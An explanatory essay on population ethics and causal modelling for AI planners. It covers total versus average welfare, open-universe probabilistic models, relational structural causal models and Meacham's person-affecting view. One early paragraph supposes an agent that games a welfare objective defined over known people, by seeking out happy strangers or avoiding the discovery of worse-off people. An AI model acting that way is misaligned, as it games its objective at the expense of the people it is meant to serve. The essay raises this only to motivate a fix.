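A town planner who tracks each resident's welfare needs a list of residents, and that list changes as people are born and die, households merge, and a census sometimes finds people nobody had counted. Each of these events changes which inputs the planner's utility function needs. A function of Ann's and Ben's welfare has no input for a child they have later, and if Ben dies, one of its inputs no longer describes anybody.

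Suppose one option leads to a world of two people who each have a welfare of 5, and another leads to a world of three people who each have a welfare of 4. Write these worlds as (5, 5) and (4, 4, 4). The second world has a higher total welfare (12 rather than 10) but a lower average (4 rather than 5), so someone who wants the highest total prefers it, while someone who wants the highest average prefers the first.

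If you know only how a person ranks two-person worlds, you can't tell whether they value total or average wellbeing. The total in a two-person world is always twice the average, so both values rank these worlds the same way. They also agree about gambles between these worlds, because doubling every value doesn't change which gamble has the highest expected value. Learning how the person ranks three-person worlds among themselves wouldn't help, because there the total is always three times the average. You can distinguish the two values only by how the person compares worlds of different sizes.

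Many other values agree with both of them about two-person worlds. Some philosophers subtract a fixed "critical level" for each person, so that adding someone improves the world only if that person's life is good enough. Depending on the level, this can favour either world:

| Value | (5, 5) | (4, 4, 4) | Preferred world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 12 | (4, 4, 4) |
| Average | 5 | 4 | (5, 5) |
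| Total, minus 1 per person | 8 | 9 | (4, 4, 4) |
| Total, minus 3 per person | 4 | 3 | (5, 5) |

When an agent discovers that someone exists, its list of known people changes even though the population doesn't. Suppose an agent knows of Ann and Ben, who each have a welfare of 5, and then learns of a hermit with a welfare of 2. The total welfare of the people it knows about rises from 10 to 12 and the average falls from 5 to 4, although nobody's life has changed. An agent that maximized this total could raise its score by searching for happy strangers, and one that maximized the average could protect its score by avoiding the discovery of people with below-average welfare. To prevent this, the value has to cover everyone who exists, known or not, so the agent needs probabilities for who exists.

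### Reasoning about objects nobody has counted

*BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced Bayesian Logic, or BLOG, a formal language for such probabilities. A BLOG model describes step by step how a possible world could come about, including how many objects it contains. The language does not require the common assumptions that the modeller knows all the objects in advance and that different names refer to different objects (*Probabilistic Programming Concepts*, 2013). Whether an object exists can depend on objects that came earlier, as a child's existence depends on its parents.

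*Introduction to BLOG Syntax* (Milch, 2007) uses the example of an urn that contains an unknown number of blue and green balls. You repeatedly draw a ball, look at its colour and put it back. You might then ask how many balls there are, or whether your first two draws produced the same ball.

Suppose the urn holds either one ball or three, with equal probability, and each ball is equally likely to be blue or green. You draw twice with replacement and see blue both times. With one ball, the probability of two blues is ½. With three balls, you draw the same one twice with probability ⅓, so the probability of two blues is ⅓ × ½ + ⅔ × ¼ = ⅓. The probability that the urn holds one ball therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the probability that you drew the same ball twice rises from about 0.67 to 0.8.

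The same uncertainty affects a total of people's welfare. Suppose Ann has two pen friends who each seem to have a welfare of 5, and the probability that they are one person using two names is 0.8. Their expected total welfare is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. If Ann later learns that they are one person, her list of people gets shorter although nobody has died.

*First-Order Open-Universe POMDPs* (Srivastava, Russell and colleagues, 2014) extends these models to decisions by agents that see only part of their surroundings and don't know which objects are there. Its method handles cases such as seeing a new object and picking it up, which earlier methods could neither represent nor solve.

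*Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) keeps the calculations manageable by adding a few generic names for unknown objects. The number of extra names depends on how deeply the theory's rules nest phrases such as "for every" and "there is". If a theory mentions Ann and Ben and its most complicated rule is about any two people, it gets two extra names. These are enough to apply the rules to unnamed people, but a total over all people also depends on how many unnamed people there are.

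None of these models specifies what would happen under an intervention. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) addresses this, using the example of a radar screen that shows identical blips for an unknown number of aircraft. One might ask whether the radar would miss at least one aircraft if there were more than 100, or whether two aircraft would have been dangerously close had there been five more. The paper's models have infinitely many variables, such as "the position of the 77th aircraft", which takes the value "undefined" if there is no 77th aircraft. Each variable has a time and depends only on earlier variables, possibly an unlimited number of them.

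In a sense this restores the fixed signature, because the list has a place for every object that might ever exist. A birth changes a value from "undefined" to a number, and an earlier variable, such as a couple's decision, can cause that change. Ibeling and Icard prove that checking whether a set of basic causal statements is consistent is in the same complexity class as it is for a finite list. But there may be no general procedure for finding out whether one variable can ever influence another.

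The infinite list leaves open the choice between total and average. A sum can count "undefined" as 0, but an average has to leave it out, or the infinitely many empty places would make the average 0. A place's number also doesn't identify who occupies it. If a couple could have had any of several children, "the first child's happiness" refers to the happiness of whichever one they have, so a value about a particular child needs more than a place number.

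### One rule for many traffic scenes

Relational causal models list types of object instead of individual objects. In 2010, Maier and colleagues published the first algorithm for learning these models from databases. *Relational Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (Piras, Negro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a social network with users, posts and reactions. One rule could be that a post's engagement depends on its content and on the sentiment of the users who react to it. The rule applies to any number of users and posts. A skeleton specifies a particular case, such as Anna and Bob both reacting to the same recipe post.

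Earlier algorithms assumed that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables. Piras and colleagues show that the best-known one can fail when the data omit an attribute such as how often users react. Their replacement allows hidden attributes, including a user's mood, but still assumes that the data include every user, post and reaction.

These models describe which attributes depend on which, but not the mechanisms needed to define counterfactuals. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026) add the mechanisms in *Relational Structural Causal Models* and ask when we can use data from one collection of objects to answer questions about another. Their main example is a street with traffic signals, pedestrians and cars.

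The model starts with a schema, which lists the types of object, their possible relations and their attributes. A signal can control a pedestrian or a car, and a pedestrian can be in a car's path. Each signal has an attribute W, which is 1 for "walk" and 0 for "drive". Each pedestrian has an attribute X, which is 1 for crossing and 0 for waiting, and each car has an attribute B, which is 1 for braking and 0 for going.

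The skeleton lists the objects and relations in one scene. In scene A, one signal controls pedestrians p1 and p2 and car c1, but not car c2. Both pedestrians are in c1's path, but only p2 is in c2's path.

There is one mechanism for each attribute, which every object of that type shares:

W = U_W

X = U_X xor (AND of W over the signals that control the pedestrian)

B = U_B xor (OR of W over the signals that control the car, and of X over the pedestrians in its path)

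Each object has its own random background variable U, which equals 1 with probability 0.3 for signals, 0.4 for pedestrians and 0.2 for cars. Without this noise, pedestrians would cross when all their signals show "walk", and cars would brake when any of their signals shows "walk" or anyone in their path is crossing. AND and OR are aggregators here, which are functions that combine any number of values into one, regardless of their order. A standard causal model doesn't need them because each of its equations takes a fixed number of inputs.

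Grounding the model means filling in the objects from a skeleton. For scene A this gives an ordinary causal model with five variables: W for the signal, X for each pedestrian and B for each car. No signal controls the second car, and an OR with no inputs is 0, so that car's equation reduces to B = U_B xor X, where X is the value for p2. If a police officer makes p2 cross, both cars brake with probability 0.8.

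A model that leaves out relations can make badly wrong predictions. In another example from Ejaz and Bareinboim, a school has 50 pairs of friends, and tutoring helps students only if their friend gets it too. 30% of students get high grades without tutoring, and 70% do if the school tutors everyone. A model in which tutoring affects only the student who receives it can match both figures. It then predicts 50% if the school tutors one student from each pair, but the true figure is still 30%.

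### What one scene reveals about another

Suppose you have unlimited observations of scene A and want to predict scene C, where two signals control one of the cars. The mechanisms are the same in both scenes, so this might seem easy. Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that it is impossible without further assumptions, and illustrate this with a second braking rule, which replaces OR over the signals with XOR. The XOR of several values is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. When every pedestrian in the car's path is waiting, the two rules give these probabilities of braking:

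| Signals showing "walk" to the car | OR rule | XOR rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In scene A no car has more than one signal, so the two rules make the same predictions. In scene C they make completely different predictions about what the car does when both of its signals show "walk".

Their general result, Theorem 3.3, covers any finite number of observed scenes and any new scene that isn't a copy of one of them with the objects renamed. To prove it, they write a logical sentence that describes exactly which objects the new scene contains and how they are related, so that it is true only of that scene. They then change a mechanism so that it behaves differently only when this sentence is true. The old and new mechanisms agree about every observed scene and disagree about the new one. Another theorem shows that even complete observations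 of a scene generally don't determine what would happen if someone intervened in it.

Ejaz and Bareinboim write about prediction and don't apply their theorem to values, but total and average welfare are similar to the two braking rules. They rank two-person worlds in the same order, just as the braking rules give the same answer for cars with at most one signal, but they can rank worlds differently when the number of people varies. The method used in the proof also works for values. If we take any utility function and add 100 to the value of every world with exactly three people, nobody could detect the change by asking only about worlds with more or fewer people.

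Watching a car with two signals would soon show which braking rule is right, but learning how someone ranks all three-person worlds would not show whether they care about the total or the average. Somebody has to ask them to compare worlds of different sizes, and people may not have a settled answer.

To escape the theorem, a modeller has to add assumptions. Ejaz and Bareinboim express these as a relational causal graph, which shows which attributes can affect which others, through which relations and possibly through which aggregators. Suppose you want to know how the car in the new scene responds to its signals and pedestrians. The observed scene can tell you if it contains a matching car that meets two conditions:

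- No hidden common cause links either car's braking to another variable.
- The inputs to the observed car's mechanism can take every combination of values that the new car's inputs can take. The data must also include each combination with some probability above zero.

One car in scene C has one signal and two pedestrians in its path, like the first car in scene A, so the observations carry over directly. The car with two signals has no such match. But if the graph includes the assumption that only the OR of the signals matters, the car's signal input is again a single 0 or 1. Scene A contains both values, so this assumption about the aggregator makes the prediction possible.

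An assumption of this kind would settle the welfare example too. If a person's value depends only on the total, then (4, 4, 4) is as good as (6, 6), which is better than (5, 5). If it depends only on the average, then (4, 4, 4) is as good as (4, 4), which is worse than (5, 5). Either assumption extends the person's ranking of two-person worlds to worlds of every size, but the ranking gives no reason to prefer one assumption to the other.

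Ejaz and Bareinboim also tested their theory with neural networks, using one network for each attribute, so every car shared the same braking network. They trained the networks on 10,000 simulated observations from each source scene, then estimated how likely each car in scene C was to brake if somebody made all the pedestrians in its path cross. They left the aggregators out of the graph, so the networks had to learn them.

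Where the source data determine the answer according to the theory, the error was often about 100 times smaller than for simpler methods, including causal models that ignore relations and relational models that ignore causation. The networks trained on scene A did badly on the car with two signals, as the theory predicts, and adding data from a third scene, B, restored their accuracy. In a test with larger scenes, networks trained on up to 50 objects stayed accurate on new scenes with up to 75.

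Another test checked whether the method can detect when the data don't determine an answer. The method trains one model to make the answer as high as possible and another to make it as low as possible, while both still fit the data. After training on two cars, one behind the other, the models gave nearly the same answer for the effect of one car on another in a queue of three. Their answers differed widely for an effect within a single car, where there is a hidden common cause.

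Choosing the wrong aggregator can make a network much less accurate. This happened when a network assumed that cars followed the majority, but they actually responded to how many signals and pedestrians were active. Using counts when cars followed the majority reduced accuracy only a little, because the majority can be computed from the counts. Similarly, a planner unsure whether to care about total or average welfare could keep total welfare and the number of people in its model, and compute either from those.

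### Existence as an effect

Ejaz and Bareinboim take the skeleton of these models as given, and suggest that other methods could find it in raw data such as images. Interventions set only attributes. A police officer can make a pedestrian cross, but no intervention adds a pedestrian to the scene, removes one or moves one into a car's path. So the model can predict how a child would affect its parents' welfare, but it can't represent the decision to have the child.

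A planner can partly get around this by supplying a probability for each skeleton ρ given each action a:

expected U of a = the sum, over all skeletons ρ, of P(ρ given a) × (expected U in ρ)

Suppose Ann and Ben have a child with probability 0.9 if they try for one. The result is (4, 4, 4) if they have a child and (5, 5) if they don't. Trying gives an expected total of 11.8 and an expected average of 4.1, compared with 10 and 5 if they don't try. The relational model doesn't supply the probabilities of having a child or help anyone choose between the total and the average.

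The formula also leaves out counterfactuals. Suppose the couple have the child and Ann wonders how her life would have gone if they hadn't. Answering her requires holding her background variables fixed. But each skeleton has its own background variables, and Ejaz and Bareinboim don't define how they correspond between skeletons of different sizes. A modeller could stipulate that Ann's background variables stay the same, but would first have to identify Ann in both skeletons.

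The only map between skeletons in their definitions is isomorphism, a one-to-one renaming of objects that preserves their types and relations. It leaves every probability unchanged, but it can't connect skeletons with different numbers of objects. An abstraction map that could do this would need a function σ, which takes each detailed skeleton to a coarser one, and a function τ_ρ for the states of each skeleton ρ. A natural condition, modelled on exact transformation, is:

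τ_ρ(P_ρ under do(i)) = P_σ(ρ) under do(ω(i))

The two pedestrians in scene A can be merged into a group that counts as crossing if either of them does. This merger works for the first car because both pedestrians are in its path. It fails for the second car because p2 is in its path but p1 isn't. If the map places the group in the second car's path, the coarse model predicts that this car brakes with probability 0.8 when only p1 crosses, but the true probability is 0.2. If the map places the group outside that path, the coarse model predicts 0.2 when only p2 crosses, but the true probability is 0.8.

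The group can't be an ordinary pedestrian either, because all pedestrians share one mechanism. When the signal shows "walk", a pedestrian crosses with probability 0.6, but at least one of two crosses with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. The coarse schema therefore needs a new type for groups, probably with their size as an attribute. Someone also has to decide whether making the group cross corresponds to making p1 cross, p2 cross, or both.

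The attributes a merged object needs depend on the value. Suppose the model merges Ann and Ben's household, (5, 5), into one object and their neighbours' household, (4, 4, 4), into another. Adding the two households' totals gives 22, the correct total for the five people. But averaging the two household averages gives 4.5, while the true average is 22 ÷ 5 = 4.4. A value based on the average can therefore be calculated correctly after the merger only if the model also keeps the size of each household.

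Fission, where one object becomes several, is harder still. A function can't map the patient to both later people, and mapping both back to the patient again raises the question of how to combine their two lives. If the division happens partway through the history, the skeleton has to change over time, with the operation as a cause of the change.

### Matching people between worlds

Totals and averages do not depend on people's identities. On a person-affecting view, roughly, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. To apply such a view, you need to know which people in one possible world correspond to which people in another.

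In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit described a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child now. The child will have a hard life, though one worth living. If she waited until she was 21, she could give a child a much better start, but it would be a different child. The child she has now would never have existed if she had waited, so it is hard to say whom her decision harms, even though most people think she should wait for her child's sake. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

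In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham (2012) proposes a solution that changes how we match people. It starts with a rule for measuring harm. A person's peak is the highest welfare that they, or the people who match them, have under any available option. If an option contains no match for them, their welfare under it counts as 0 when we find the peak. An option's harm is the total amount by which the people who exist under it fall below their peaks. An option is permissible if no other option does less harm.

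This rule treats adding happy people differently from adding unhappy people. Suppose you can create either nobody or two people, one with a welfare of 5 and the other with −5. Creating nobody does no harm, but creating both does 5 units of harm, because the unhappy person's peak is 0. The happy person's welfare doesn't offset this harm, even though the two welfare levels add up to 0.

For matching, Meacham uses what he calls a saturating counterpart relation. For each pair of worlds, and separately in each direction, it has to meet four conditions:

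1. Each person has at most one match in the other world, and no two people share a match.
2. Anyone who exists before the choice matches somebody with exactly the same past.
3. As many people as possible have a match.
4. No other matching that meets the first three conditions gives the option a lower harm.

In Parfit's case, the girl matches herself because she exists before the choice. The third condition then requires the two possible children to match each other. If a child born now would have a welfare of 5 and a child born later would have a welfare of 10, having the child now does 5 units of harm and waiting does none, so the girl should wait.

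If none of these people exists yet, the rule permits only (5, 5) in a choice between (5, 5) and (4, 4, 4). Both people in the smaller world match somebody with a welfare of 4, so they are at their peak of 5 and that option does no harm. In the larger world, two of the three people match somebody with a welfare of 5, so each falls 1 short of their peak. The third has no match and is at a peak of 4, so the larger world does 2 units of harm in total.

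Here the answer agrees with the average, but that isn't always so:

| Choice | Higher total | Higher average | Permissible on Meacham's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) or (4, 4, 4) | (4, 4, 4) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| (10) or (10, 5) | (10, 5) | (10) | Both |
| 10 people at 100, or 2,000 people at 1 | 2,000 people at 1 | 10 people at 100 | 10 people at 100 |

In the second row, the person at 10 in the larger world matches the only person in the smaller one, and the extra person is at their peak welfare of 5, so neither option does harm. In the third row, ten of the 2,000 people are each matched with someone whose welfare is 100. Each of the ten falls 99 below their peak, so the total harm is 990 units, however many more people there are. The view thus avoids what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller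 population with excellent lives.

A saturating counterpart relation connects worlds with different numbers of people, which an isomorphism cannot do. But it connects worlds at the same level of detail, so it can't replace an abstraction map. Because it is one-to-one, it also can't match a patient with both of the people who wake up after fission. The fourth condition refers to welfare, so we can't work out who matches whom from the causal facts alone.

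Michelle Hutchinson objected that the view is too strict about having children. According to Meacham, her worry is that it almost never permits people to create happy lives, while other person-affecting views nearly always do. Parents could usually have had a slightly happier child by waiting or choosing differently, and the saturating relation counts that child as a match for the one they had.

Meacham discusses a case in which parents could give the same child either a great life or one barely worth living, without making anyone else worse off. He argues that a view permitting both choices fits poorly with person-affecting intuitions. This is a good reason to be wary of saying that creating happy people is always permissible. It doesn't fully answer Hutchinson, whose worry also covers choices between different possible children. But a view that permits all of those choices would also permit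 the 14-year-old girl to have her child now.

The view also violates a standard principle of rational choice, that adding a third option shouldn't change how you rank the first two. Meacham acknowledges that this is a powerful objection. In the earlier choice between (10) and (10, 5), both options are permissible. If we add a third option, (9, 9), the second person in (10, 5) now matches somebody with a welfare of 9, which is 4 higher than their own. The harms are 0 for (10), 4 for (10, 5) and 1 for (9, 9), so (10, 5) is no longer permissible and (10) still is, even though the added option is itself impermissible.

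A defender can reply that the third option is relevant because it shows that the second person could have had a much better life. But then no utility function defined on single worlds can represent the view, since how harmful a world is depends on what else was possible. U∘τ therefore can't transfer the view from one model to another, and the high-level model must also preserve the list of available options. If it leaves out (9, 9), a planner who uses it will wrongly conclude that (10, 5) is permissible.
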